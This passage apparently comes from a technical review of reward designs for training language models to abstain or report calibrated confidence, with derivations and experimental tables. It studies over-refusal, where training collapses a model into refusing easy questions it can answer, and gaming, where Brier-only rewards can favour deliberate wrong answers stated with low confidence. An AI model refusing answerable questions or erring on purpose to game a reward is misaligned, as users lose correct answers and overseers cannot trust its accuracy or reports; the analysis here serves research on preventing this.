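To test the theory on language models, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions with L = 4.5. They built the training set so that answering every question would lose points. The model's measured accuracy was 15% to 35% on four-fifths of the questions and at least 90% on the rest. They restricted the first token of each response to two choices, one that began an answer and one that refused and ended the response, which let them read the exact probability of answering without sampling.

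The experimenters then tracked 500 easy questions held out of training. In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was below 0.00002. When the experimenters forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training, so it hadn't lost the answers.

A control run used the same questions and random choices but removed the reward signal from the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three repeats, so the hard questions caused the refusals on the easy ones. At the end of the main runs, the reward gradient on a fixed set of test questions was zero and the gradient of the KL penalty was below 10⁻⁹. In the control, the reward gradient was 108 at the same step.

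The collapse also happened in a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model. This model was already cautious, answering only about half of the questions it could get right when it was allowed to refuse. Its median probability of answering easy questions collapsed by step 10, stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, and returned to 1.0 somewhere between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The mean reached only 0.65, so the model was still refusing many easy questions. In the control run, it was answering almost all easy questions by step 10.

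The late recovery fits the theory, but few developers would continue training for thousands of steps after the model stopped answering. The experiments also don't show how often ordinary training would cause the same collapse. Che and colleagues designed the mixture to cause it, used one family of models, and had the model decide whether to refuse only at the start of its response. A model that can reason before deciding might have much better information about which questions to refuse.

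### Refusals in the model's own words

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) provides some evidence on refusals without a special first token. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school arithmetic problems and let it write "I don't know". When it answered training problems, it was right 70% of the time, so answering everything would lose points once the penalty for a wrong answer passed the break-even value of about 2.3. The model kept answering at a penalty of about 2.9, but at four times the break-even value it ended up answering at most 3% of the test problems in both runs.

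They explain why the model does not stop answering at a penalty of 2.9. At first, answering has a lower expected reward than abstaining, so the model answers less often, but the answers it still gives help it improve. Once its accuracy passes about 75%, answering has the higher expected reward. If the model reaches that accuracy before it stops answering, it starts to answer more often again.

Most of the evidence for this comes from logic puzzles, where the model could earn a small guaranteed reward for an unsupported claim or a larger one for a claim with valid supporting work. Below the break-even point, Bottman and Oblomkov compared nine runs that gave the larger reward only for valid work with nine that gave it at random, at the model's original success rate. Five of the nine runs with real checking avoided collapse, while all nine with random rewards collapsed. Random rewards give the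 model no reason to improve, so it can't reach the break-even point before collapsing.

For abstention, this suggests starting with a low penalty and raising it only once the model's accuracy is above the new threshold. With a similar schedule on the harder puzzles, the model kept giving supported answers at least 67% of the time in all three runs. When training used the strict reward from the start, that share fell to between 4% and 15%. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't try the schedule on abstention.

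Another approach adjusts the reward during training. The method in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), designed for models that use search, sets the reward for refusing at one minus the model's estimated chance of answering correctly. This reward falls towards −1 if the model refuses far too often and rises towards 1 if it refuses far too rarely. The adjustment directly counters a drift to total refusal, but it requires a reasonable estimate of how often the model should refuse.

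### Where abstention rewards have worked

The best-known success is *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used L = 1 and trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. With retrieved documents, Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers fell from 43.5% before training to 19.4% after, and its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. After training, it abstained on the remaining 24%.

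When the same model was rewarded only for correct answers, it got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong. Adding the abstention reward therefore reduced right answers by 3.7 percentage points and wrong answers by 20.1. If the difference comes from the questions that the model with the abstention reward refused, only about 15% of its answers to them would have been right. That is well below the 50% threshold, so these refusals look justified. Averaged over four test sets, both reductions were larger, at 7.8 points for right answers and 28.9 for wrong ones.

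Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for abstaining while keeping 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't affect GRPO's normalized advantages, so each version is equivalent to a different L:

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent L | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
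| −0.5 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

From the second row to the third, the model abstained on another 9.7% of questions, which removed 6.1 points of right answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones. About 63% of the extra refusals would have been right, which falls between the two thresholds, as it should. Those refusals are worthwhile for a user with L = 3 but a loss for a user with L = 1, so a developer has to choose which of these users to train the model for.

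Che and colleagues argue that such results don't contradict their theory. With L = 1 the intended threshold is already 1/2, so group normalization doesn't distort it, and with retrieved documents the models may be accurate enough that answering everything doesn't lose points. They make the same argument about TIAR, another method that reduced wrong answers without runaway refusal at L = 1. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, TIAR bases its abstention reward on the model's accuracy over several sampled answers and adds that reward after group normalization.

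This defence works for TruthRL's main result but not for all its results. With L = 3 and about 60% accuracy, answering everything would lose almost 0.6 points per question, yet the model answered two-thirds of the questions. Without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B got only 35% right when trained for correctness alone, so answering everything would lose points even at L = 1. The model trained with the abstention reward still answered a third of the questions and got about three-quarters of those right. Real models can evidently learn which questions to refuse under conditions that favour collapse, at least when the penalty is moderate.

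The difference may be that these models could tell easy questions from hard ones early enough in training, perhaps because they could write something before deciding, which the first-token test did not allow. Developers who train abstention should therefore track how often the model answers questions it is known to get right. The average reward won't show whether the model is refusing questions it could answer, and overall coverage might look reasonable even if it is.

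### Answering every time and applying the threshold in use

Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training instead. The model must answer every question and give a confidence, and the system that serves the answers withholds any whose confidence is below the threshold. In the example with two kinds of question, a calibrated model would report 0.9 on the easy ones and 0.2 on the hard ones. A user with L = 4.5 would see only the answers to easy questions, while a user with L = 0.2, whose threshold is 0.17, would see all the answers. Either user could change the threshold later without retraining the model.

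The gradient of the Brier score doesn't contain the factor a(1−a), because the model answers every question during training. Each answer gets a correctness label, and the gradient on the confidence is proportional to the difference between the confidence and the true probability that the answer is correct. In the simulation where the abstention reward led the model to refuse every question, the model trained with the Brier score answered 44.2% of questions and earned 0.194 of the 0.199 points available.

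Confidence needs a training signal over its whole range. In one simulation, Che and colleagues gave every confidence value below the threshold the same score, and the vanishing gradient returned. Confidence fell until it was just below the threshold of 0.75, then stopped at 0.7499. Confidence written as text has a similar weakness at values the model rarely writes.

The reward also needs to keep the model trying. Suppose it pays w for a right answer and subtracts the squared confidence error. With calibrated confidence, an answer with probability p of being right earns on average

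$$wp - p(1-p) = (w-1)p + p^2.$$

When the weight on correctness, w, is 0, a deliberate error with confidence zero can score higher than an honest attempt. On a question with a 10% chance of success, an honest attempt scores only 0.01 higher than a deliberate error when w is 1, as in RLCR, and 0.11 higher when w is 2. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score. The extra weight doesn't change which confidence maximizes the expected reward. They base the recommendation on algebra and didn't compare weights, since all their experiments used a weight of 2.

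With this reward and the same mixture of questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. Neither model stopped answering, which was the main point of the test.

The results give less evidence about whether the confidence was informative. The final Brier scores were 0.22 for the smaller model and 0.05 for the larger one. If accuracy was measured on the same questions, always reporting the average accuracy would have scored about the same. The confidence also came from a linear probe rather than from the model's own statements. The probe read the model's internal state after the question and before the answer, so it couldn't distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

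### Averaging over every threshold

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried both approaches and found stated confidence much easier to train. They first picked a random threshold t for each training question, told the model its value, and penalized wrong answers by t/(1−t). They wanted a single model that would adapt to any user's threshold.

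In preliminary runs with Qwen3-4B on mathematics, the model refused about as often whatever threshold it was given. It refused too much even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute this to noise from constantly changing thresholds. The penalties are also extreme at high thresholds. A threshold of 0.99 means a penalty of 99, and the average penalty over all thresholds between 0 and 1 is infinite. Training therefore strongly favors refusal if the model ignores the stated threshold.

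Their second method has the model answer and state a confidence c, then averages the reward over all the thresholds users might choose. To keep the reward bounded, they rescale it so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which leaves the threshold at t. Users with thresholds below c see the answer, and the rest get an abstention. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the abstentions contribute

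$$\int_c^1 (2t-1)\,dt = c - c^2.$$

A calibration reward can be understood as the average of many abstention rewards, one for each user's confidence threshold. When the model states confidence c, this average is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is exactly the RLCR reward. If more users have thresholds near 0 or 1, weighting those thresholds more heavily gives a different proper scoring rule.

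On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the model given this training reached an AUROC of 0.90 and an accuracy of 39.5%, compared with 0.79 and 36.1% for the model trained only on correctness. Its Brier score was 0.16, well below the 0.24 it would have got by always stating its average accuracy. This is better evidence for applying the threshold when the model is used than Che and colleagues' own runs, because the model stated its confidence in words and that confidence was clearly informative.

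The thresholds would not have worked as intended on a new kind of question. On SimpleQA's factual questions, the model trained on mathematics had an AUROC of 0.70, up from 0.56 before training. But it was right only 6% of the time, and its calibration error was 0.46. Someone who asked to see only answers with at least a 50% chance of being right would have got far more wrong answers than expected. Before applying thresholds in a new area, a developer would have to rescale the model's confidence using labelled answers from that area.

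The software around the model should also apply the threshold, because models do this poorly themselves. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models from several developers the penalty for a wrong answer and let them abstain. The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

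Applying Chow's rule to the models' stated confidence improved every model's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 at penalties of 10 or more. But all ten models still scored below zero, so users would have done better to refuse every answer than to rely on the stated confidence.

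## Rewards and targets that separate right from wrong answers

Withholding low-confidence answers helps a user only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. RLCR rewards that ordering, but it can give a larger reward for lowering average confidence to match average accuracy. Some newer methods reward the ordering directly. Others still train confidence to match a target, but the target is not simply the answer's own correctness label.

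### Paying for the ranking

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among a model's most confident answers against coverage, the fraction of answers kept. It starts with only the most confident answer and adds the rest one at a time, in order of decreasing confidence. The average of these error rates is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better.

A model that ranks its answers at random has an AURC equal to its overall error rate, so AURC can fall because either the ranking or the accuracy improves. In the 100-question example, AURC would be 0.40 for constant confidence, 0.19 for the informative model and 0.10 for a perfect ranking.

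*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* turns AURC into a reward called RLSR, for Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward. Here is how it works for four answers:

| Stated confidence | Answer | Error rate if the user keeps answers down to here | Rank weight | RLSR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Right | 0 | 2.08 | +2.08 |
| 0.8 | Wrong | 1/2 | 1.08 | −1.08 |
| 0.6 | Right | 1/3 | 0.58 | +0.58 |
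| 0.3 | Wrong | 1/2 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The most confident answer belongs to all four kept sets and makes up 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of them, so its weight is the sum of these fractions, 2.08. The least confident answer belongs only to the full set, so its weight is 0.25. The AURC is the total weight of the wrong answers divided by four, which is 0.33. If the middle two answers swapped confidences, the AURC would fall to 0.21, the lowest possible value with two errors in four answers.

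In RLSR, the reward for an answer is its weight if the answer is right and minus that weight if it is wrong. In the main experiments, the trainer ranked all 1,536 answers together, 32 for each of 48 questions. It then subtracted each question's average reward from the rewards for that question's answers, as GRPO normally does.

Unlike RLCR, this reward does not increase when a model switches to a better constant confidence. If tied answers share the average of their weights, a model that always states 0.9 earns 0.20 per answer in the 100-question example, the same as a model that always states 0.6. The informative model earns 0.61.

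### Why a ranking reward loses calibration

If an answer has probability p of being right and its confidence gives it the rank weight w, its expected reward is

$$wp - w(1-p) = w(2p-1).$$

A higher confidence rank increases the expected reward when p, the answer's chance of being right, is above 1/2, and decreases it when p is below 1/2. A model therefore does best by stating the highest confidence in the pool for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, and the lowest for one with a 40% chance. The reward also depends only on the order of the confidences, so answers given a confidence of 0.9 need not be right 90% of the time.

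The same incentive can eventually damage the ranking. Suppose that in a pool of four, an answer with a 95% chance of being right ranks first and one with a 60% chance ranks second. If they swapped places, the weaker answer's expected reward would rise from 0.22 to 0.42, while the stronger one's would fall from 1.88 to 0.98. The pool's total expected reward would fall by 0.70, but GRPO credits each answer only with its own reward. A model that fully followed this incentive would state a confidence of 1.0 for every answer more likely to be right than wrong, and 0 for all the others.

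RLSR also has no separate reward for correctness. An answer alone at the bottom of a pool of 1,536 has a weight of 1/1536, so its reward hardly depends on whether it is right. Because the model samples its confidence as text, RLSR can only train it on values it already writes. Wang and colleagues tried to ease this limit with CalibSFT.

### What RLSR achieved

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same modified HotpotQA questions as Damani and colleagues used. These results average two versions of the test, one with missing paragraphs and one without:

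| Training | AURC | ECE | Accuracy of the most confident 10% | Accuracy of the most confident 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 37.8% |
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% |

RLCR had by far the best calibration, with an ECE of 0.05, but its most confident tenth of answers was only slightly more accurate than its most confident half. To remove differences in accuracy, the experimenters also compared average confidence on questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong. RLCR's average was 0.45 on right answers and 0.39 on wrong ones, while RLSR's was 0.89 and 0.52. The RLCR model had come close to the constant confidence that this kind of reward allows, which could not be seen from its ECE.

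However, RLCR did worse here than in Damani and colleagues' own experiments. Their RLCR model got 62% of all its HotpotQA answers right, with an AUROC of 0.69. In this experiment, even the most confident half of RLCR's answers were right only 47% of the time on one version of the test and 54% on the other. RLSR might have a smaller lead over a better RLCR run.

RLSR's lead over RLCR also varied. With missing paragraphs, RLSR had an AURC of 0.44 and RLCR 0.55, but with all paragraphs present, RLSR had 0.44 and RLCR 0.46. In five repeats of the test with answers sampled at a low temperature, the average gap was 0.03 instead of 0.07, still larger than the variation between repeats. After training on mathematics, the average gap was 0.02.

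On six sets of questions unlike the training data, RLSR's AURC was 0.41, compared with 0.46 for RLCR and 0.44 for the untrained model. RLCR's calibration advantage nearly disappeared there, with an average ECE of about 0.23 compared with about 0.28 for RLSR.

RLSR adds almost no computing time, because sorting 1,536 numbers is fast. It seems to need large batches. With 32 questions per batch instead of 48, AURC stayed at 0.44 on HotpotQA but rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on mathematics. The experimenters suspect that the extra training steps made the model forget some of its mathematics, but they didn't check whether RLCR has the same problem.

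A developer who can sample several answers per question may not need a ranking reward. With confidence measured by agreement among eight answers, the model trained only for correctness had an AURC of 0.37 on HotpotQA, better than RLSR's 0.44 with stated confidence. RLSR combined with sampling reached 0.35.

### A medical test with very low coverage

The experimenters also tested the HotpotQA models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. All three trained models got 57% to 59% of the questions right. The experimenters wanted the answers they kept to be at least 75% accurate as a group, so they chose a threshold on 1,272 questions and then applied it to another 1,273.

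The correctness-only model couldn't reach the target at any threshold, because even its most confident answers were right only 66.6% of the time. RLSR kept 3.0% of the test answers, and 78.9% of those were correct. RLCR kept 1.4%, and 72.2% of those were correct, just missing the target.

These percentages correspond to about 38 answers for RLSR, 30 of them right, and 18 for RLCR, 13 of them right. If one more of RLCR's answers had been right, its accuracy would have been above 75%, so the test is weak evidence that RLSR controls errors better. With either model, a hospital would have to send at least 97% of the questions to a doctor.

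### Choosing what confidence should match

A reward can keep the squared error and replace the correctness label with a different target, instead of ranking answers. GRPO already samples several answers to each question, so the target can be the share of them that are right. This share is steadier than a single label. For a question the model gets right half the time, the standard deviation is 0.18 for the share over eight answers and 0.5 for a single label. The drawback is that right and wrong answers to the same question get the same target.

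A mixed target tries to combine the two. If z is the answer's own label, r the success rate of its group and m the weight on the label, the target is

$$t = mz + (1-m)r.$$

Suppose the model gets a question right with probability s, but this particular answer has probability p. In a group of G answers, r includes the answer itself, so its expected value is (p + (G−1)s)/G. The confidence that minimizes the expected squared error is the average target, which works out as

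$$s + \left(m + \frac{1-m}{G}\right)(p-s).$$

The best report therefore lies between the question's success rate and the answer's own chance of being right. Here are the results for a question with a 50% success rate and groups of eight, when half the answers have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 10% chance:

| Weight on the answer's own label | Best report for the better answers | Best report for the worse answers | ECE | Brier score |
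|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0.175 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

Even when an answer's own label gets no direct weight, the answer makes up one-eighth of its group, so a small difference remains between the targets for right and wrong answers. The mixed target reduces the noise from the answer's own label, but it reduces the difference between good and bad answers by the same factor. It mainly helps the model learn how hard each question is.

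Mixing can also put answers to different questions in the wrong order. With equal weights, the best report is 0.675 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right, if the model gets that question right 90% of the time. The best report is only 0.525 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, if the model gets that question right 30% of the time. No single rescaling formula can undo this, because the shift depends on the question.

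*CALIBER* compares the targets under the same conditions, using squared error throughout and models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. The models trained on mathematics and stated their confidence after answering:

| Target | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer's own label (RLCR) | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| Question's success rate | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
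| Half of each | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |

The question's success rate did surprisingly well as a target, even though it barely distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same question. This weakness doesn't show in the AUROC because the AUROC pools answers from all questions. The test had 1,000 questions with three answers each, which makes about 1.5 million pairs of a right and a wrong answer. At most 2,000 of those pair answers to the same question. The AUROC therefore measures almost entirely whether the model recognizes hard questions, and is of very little help to a user choosing between two answers to the same question.

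### DCPO and its absolute error

Ma and colleagues use a mixed target in DCPO, along with separate rewards for different parts of the response. The correctness reward affects only the reasoning and the answer, and the confidence reward affects only the written number, so a model can't gain from answering wrongly on purpose.

DCPO's confidence reward is the negative of the absolute difference between confidence and target. Absolute error is lowest on average when confidence equals the median target, whereas squared error is lowest at the mean. Ma and colleagues' proof that the best confidence equals the success rate assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, and absolute error isn't one.

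The difference matters most for answers that are nearly as likely to be wrong as right. These are the best reports for a question with a 50% success rate, with groups of eight and equal weights:

| Chance that this answer is right | Best report with squared error | Best report with absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.725 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.275 | 0.25 |

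Absolute error favours the median, but including the group's success rate in the target limits the resulting exaggeration. If the answer's own label were the only target, the best reports would be 1 for the first two answers and 0 for the others. With the mixed target, the exaggeration slightly offsets the pull towards the question's success rate for answers at 90% and 10%, but it creates a wide gap between answers at 60% and 40%.

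Ma and colleagues' own comparison doesn't isolate this effect, since every version of DCPO used absolute error. These are averages over five mathematics tests:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Full DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Success rate only | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| Answer's own label only | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| Mixed target without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |

Separating the rewards made the largest difference. Using only the answer's own label raised ECE very little, so any exaggeration harmed calibration only slightly on these tests. The mixed target had the best AUROC on both AIME sets, at 0.91 and 0.95, compared with 0.83 and 0.72 for the label alone. But each AIME set has only 30 problems, and on the larger MATH-500 all three targets had an AUROC of 0.86 or 0.87.

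Other groups' results are mixed on whether DCPO discriminates better than RLCR. On mathematics, DCPO's AUROC was lower than RLCR's in the CalibSFT experiments and slightly higher in the CREDO experiments.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can state its confidence before it starts to reason, which would let a system send hard questions elsewhere without generating an answer first. At that point the model has seen only the question, so its confidence can't reflect a mistake in a solution it hasn't written yet. At best, it can report its chance of solving the question.

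In the example with a 50% success rate, the best confidence before reasoning is 0.5 every time. If every question were like this one, that confidence would have an AUROC of 0.5. Confidence stated after the answer could be 0.9 or 0.1, which would give an AUROC of 0.90.

*CALIBER* includes a 30-billion-parameter model that stated its confidence only before reasoning, with the question's success rate as its target. Its ECE of 0.023 was among the lowest in the comparison, but the confidence it learned to state was almost uninformative, with an AUROC of 0.508. Its Brier score of 0.143 was about what it would have got by always stating its average accuracy of 83%. The 7-billion-parameter version had an AUROC of 0.681, so a model can learn to give useful confidence before reasoning.

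Similarly, in early versions of CALIBER's method, the model's stated confidence soon settled on a few values and never recovered. CALIBER attributes this to a difference in how much the rewards vary. All the answers to a question share the same success rate, so if the model states similar confidences before each one, their confidence rewards are nearly equal. The correctness rewards vary much more and dominate the total.

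The finished method asks for confidence before and after reasoning. The target for the first confidence is the question's success rate, and the target for the second is the answer's own correctness label. To prevent the collapse, the method trains the first confidence alone for 400 of the 500 steps in the smaller model and 100 in the larger one. CoCA also asks for confidence first, but it avoids the problem by applying the confidence reward only to the stated confidence. The simplified version in this comparison left that out, so the near-constant result isn't a fair test of CoCA.

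CALIBER's final confidence had an ECE of 0.028 and an AUROC of 0.806 in the smaller model, both better than RLCR's. In the larger model, RLCR had a slightly better AUROC and Brier score. The researchers chose each method's best checkpoint using the same questions that produced these results, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

The gains were clearer on new kinds of question. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the larger CALIBER model had an ECE of 0.025 and an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.130 and 0.618 for RLCR. But training a single confidence on the question's success rate gave about the same AUROC, 0.733.

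Swapping the two targets made calibration much worse on new questions but usually had little effect on discrimination. On TriviaQA, the larger model's ECE rose from 0.111 to 0.256, while its AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.840. What the smaller model had written affected its confidence only slightly. On the new question sets, its confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points after a right answer and fell by 3.6 after a wrong one.

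### Asking only for a gap

Some methods require better answers to have higher confidence than worse ones, without setting a target value for either. *When to Trust LLMs* (2024) proposed a reward for giving higher confidence to better responses. The newer methods differ mainly in which answers they compare.

Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, compare right and wrong answers to the same question about an image. Their penalty for each pair is

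$$\max\bigl(0,\; 0.05 - (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{wrong}})\bigr).$$

A right answer at 0.80 and a wrong one at 0.75 satisfy this completely. The method separates right from wrong answers to the same question, which a question's success rate can't do, but it doesn't constrain how confidence compares across questions. A model could state 0.95 for right answers and 0.90 for wrong ones on a question it nearly always gets wrong and still avoid the penalty. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the penalty is zero whatever confidence the model states.

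Cui and colleagues partly address this with a second penalty, which requires lower confidence when the same question comes with a corrupted image. They report that the first penalty mainly improved accuracy and the second mainly improved calibration. They measured accuracy, ECE and the Brier score, so they didn't directly test whether the first penalty improved discrimination.

They argue that a relative target suits the available information better because a label of 0 or 1 isn't a calibrated probability. This is a weak objection to RLCR, because the Brier score is proper. A better reason to compare answers directly is that shifting every confidence by the same amount then doesn't increase the reward.

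*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLCM, which compares confidence at different points in a single piece of reasoning. The trainer cuts the reasoning off at several points, has the model answer several times from each, and records how often it is right. A probe estimates this success rate from the model's internal state. The model earns extra reward for the gap between the probe's average confidence at points with a success rate of at least 50% and its average at the other points.

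If every point has a success rate of at least 50%, the second average counts as zero, so the reward is no longer relative and the model can increase it just by raising the probe's confidence. The probe's separate training on the measured success rates counteracts this by keeping its confidence close to the real frequencies.

On five mathematics tests, RLCM had an average ECE of 0.091, compared with 0.189 for RLCR, but a probe on the untrained model already had an ECE of 0.101. The gap reward contributed less than the extra measurements during reasoning. On the 2024 AIME problems, a squared-error reward on the final confidence gave an ECE of 0.224, the same kind of reward at intermediate points gave 0.064, and the gap reward gave 0.061. On the 2025 problems, the gap reward had a larger advantage over the intermediate squared-error reward, with an ECE of 0.123 compared with 0.171. The extra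 answers make training take more compute, and a user needs the probe to read the confidence.

The main results don't include AUROC, but a voting experiment gives indirect evidence about how well confidence separates right from wrong answers to a given question. It compared two ways of choosing among several sampled answers, by majority vote or by highest total confidence. Weighting by confidence raised RLCM's accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8% and the correctness-only model's from 71.9% to 72.3%. It lowered RLCR's from 68.3% to 67.5%, so RLCR's stated confidence didn't help choose among its answers to the same question.

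In *ORCE* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model still states its confidence, but only after its answer is fixed. Training uses several sampled responses to estimate how likely each answer is to be right, and rewards the model for ranking its confidences in the same order. Because the answer is already fixed, the confidence reward can't directly push the model towards worse answers. Li and colleagues report better calibration and error detection with little loss of accuracy.

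### When only two levels matter

*Scaling with Confidence* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents C3RL, in which the model states its confidence as a whole number from 1 to 10. On top of the usual reward for correctness, the model gains a fixed bonus β if its answer is right and its confidence is above 5, or if its answer is wrong and its confidence is 5 or below. Otherwise it loses β. A third term rewards solving questions the original model always got wrong and penalizes errors on questions the original model always got right.

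For an answer with probability p of being right, stating a confidence above 5 earns an average reward of β(2p−1), and stating 5 or less earns the negative of that. The reward is therefore the same for 6 and 10. A model can give the same confidence to an answer with a 55% chance of being right and one with a 99% chance without losing any reward, so any finer ranking has to come from the original model or from chance.

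The results are consistent with this limit. On three sets of text questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with C3RL had an average AUROC of 0.696 and an ECE of 0.107, compared with 0.674 and 0.163 for RLCR. With a 3-billion-parameter model, C3RL was more accurate than RLCR, but its AUROC (0.691 compared with 0.709) and ECE were worse. C3RL also had the lowest AUROC on mathematics of the five methods that Wang and colleagues tested with CalibSFT.

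In the same experiments, Yang and colleagues trained the smaller model with SaySelf, whose reward they describe as the Brier score alone, without any reward for correctness. On questions like those in training, accuracy fell from 37.2% to 13.1%, while ECE improved from 0.134 to 0.060, the best of all the methods. Deliberate errors with low confidence would produce this result, but the averages don't prove that the errors were deliberate.

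### Ranking first and rescaling afterwards

A developer could train with a ranking reward and then fit a rescaling formula to a few hundred labelled answers. Rescaling keeps the order of the answers, so this could combine RLSR's ranking with calibrated confidence scores.

No published experiment seems to have tested this combination. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* applied temperature scaling only to the correctness-only model. On MedQA, the scaling narrowed the model's confidence values from a range of 0.5 to 1.0 to about 0.50 to 0.62. Those values had done little to rank right answers above wrong ones before scaling, and the model still couldn't reach 75% accuracy at any threshold afterward.

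The closest evidence comes from tests that used labelled answers to choose confidence thresholds, a method that also works when confidence isn't calibrated. RLSR's threshold on MedQA was chosen this way, but only a few dozen answers passed it. Wang, Zuo and colleagues used labelled answers to decide when RLCM should stop reasoning and answer. RLCM's accuracy followed the chosen targets more closely than RLCR's, which moved in steps because RLCR gave only a few different confidence values. Neither test checked whether a user could read a confidence value as the probability that the answer was correct.

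Rescaling can't restore distinctions that training has removed. Suppose four answers have chances of 95%, 60%, 40% and 10% of being right, and a ranking reward has pushed confidence to 1 for the first two and 0 for the others. The best rescaling would change the 1s to about 0.78 and the 0s to 0.25, which keeps 72% of the original probabilities' resolution. A developer could limit this loss by stopping training before confidence clusters at 0 and 1.

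Rescaling may not carry over to new kinds of question, but RLCR's calibration didn't carry over well either. A fair experiment would rescale both RLCR and RLSR on the same labelled answers and compare their Brier scores on new kinds of question.

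## Testing whether trained confidence is informative

To test whether a calibration reward has made confidence informative, a developer needs a few thousand graded answers and a comparison model trained on the same questions for correctness alone. Every common measure misses some kind of failure, so the test takes six steps. Two invented models show how the steps work together.

Each model answers 1,000 questions, half from an easy dataset and half from a hard one. Each gets 90% right on the easy dataset and 30% on the hard one. The flat model has learned to recognise the dataset and nothing more, so it states 0.9 on every easy question and 0.3 on every hard one. The sorting model also separates answers within each dataset:

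| Dataset | Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 400 | 380 |
| Easy | 0.7 | 100 | 70 |
| Hard | 0.7 | 100 | 70 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 400 | 80 |

Both models have an ECE of zero. They differ on most of the other measures:

| Step | Measure | Flat model | Sorting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brier improvement over one overall base rate | 38% | 48% |
| 1 | Brier improvement over each dataset's base rate | 0% | 17% |
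| 2 | AUROC, datasets pooled | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 2 | AUROC, easy dataset | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 2 | AUROC, hard dataset | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Effective number of values within each dataset | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Accuracy on the hard dataset (31% for the correctness-only model) | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | Known questions in the hard dataset kept at a threshold of 0.5 | 0 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| 6 | AUROC on a new dataset | 0.50 | 0.70 |

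### Checking the records before scoring

Besides auditing the labels, developers should check where each confidence value came from. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) corrects its earlier version, which had reported that DeepSeek-R1 stood by its wrong answers more often than its right ones. In one part of the test, R1 had declined to answer 71 of 72 questions. The software recorded the refusals as confident answers, and the grader marked them wrong. In another dataset, a parser found no confidence value in 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 responses and filled in 50 each time.

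Cacioli excludes such cases and reports how many there were. *ConfidenceBench* keeps refusals and scores each as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving them out inflates the score of a model that refuses hard questions. A developer can avoid both this inflation and made-up confidence values by scoring only the confidence the model stated and reporting the share of missing answers at each level of difficulty.

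### Step 1: compare with a constant

The baseline is a reporter that states the base rate b every time, which has a Brier score of b(1−b). *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a benchmark built on prediction-market questions, reports the improvement over this baseline as the Brier skill score:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score}}{b(1-b)}.$$

The base rate has to come from the same questions. If the model is right on 90% of them, stating 90% confidence every time would give a Brier score of 0.09. A score of 0.12 is worse than that, even though it is better than the 0.25 from stating 50% every time.

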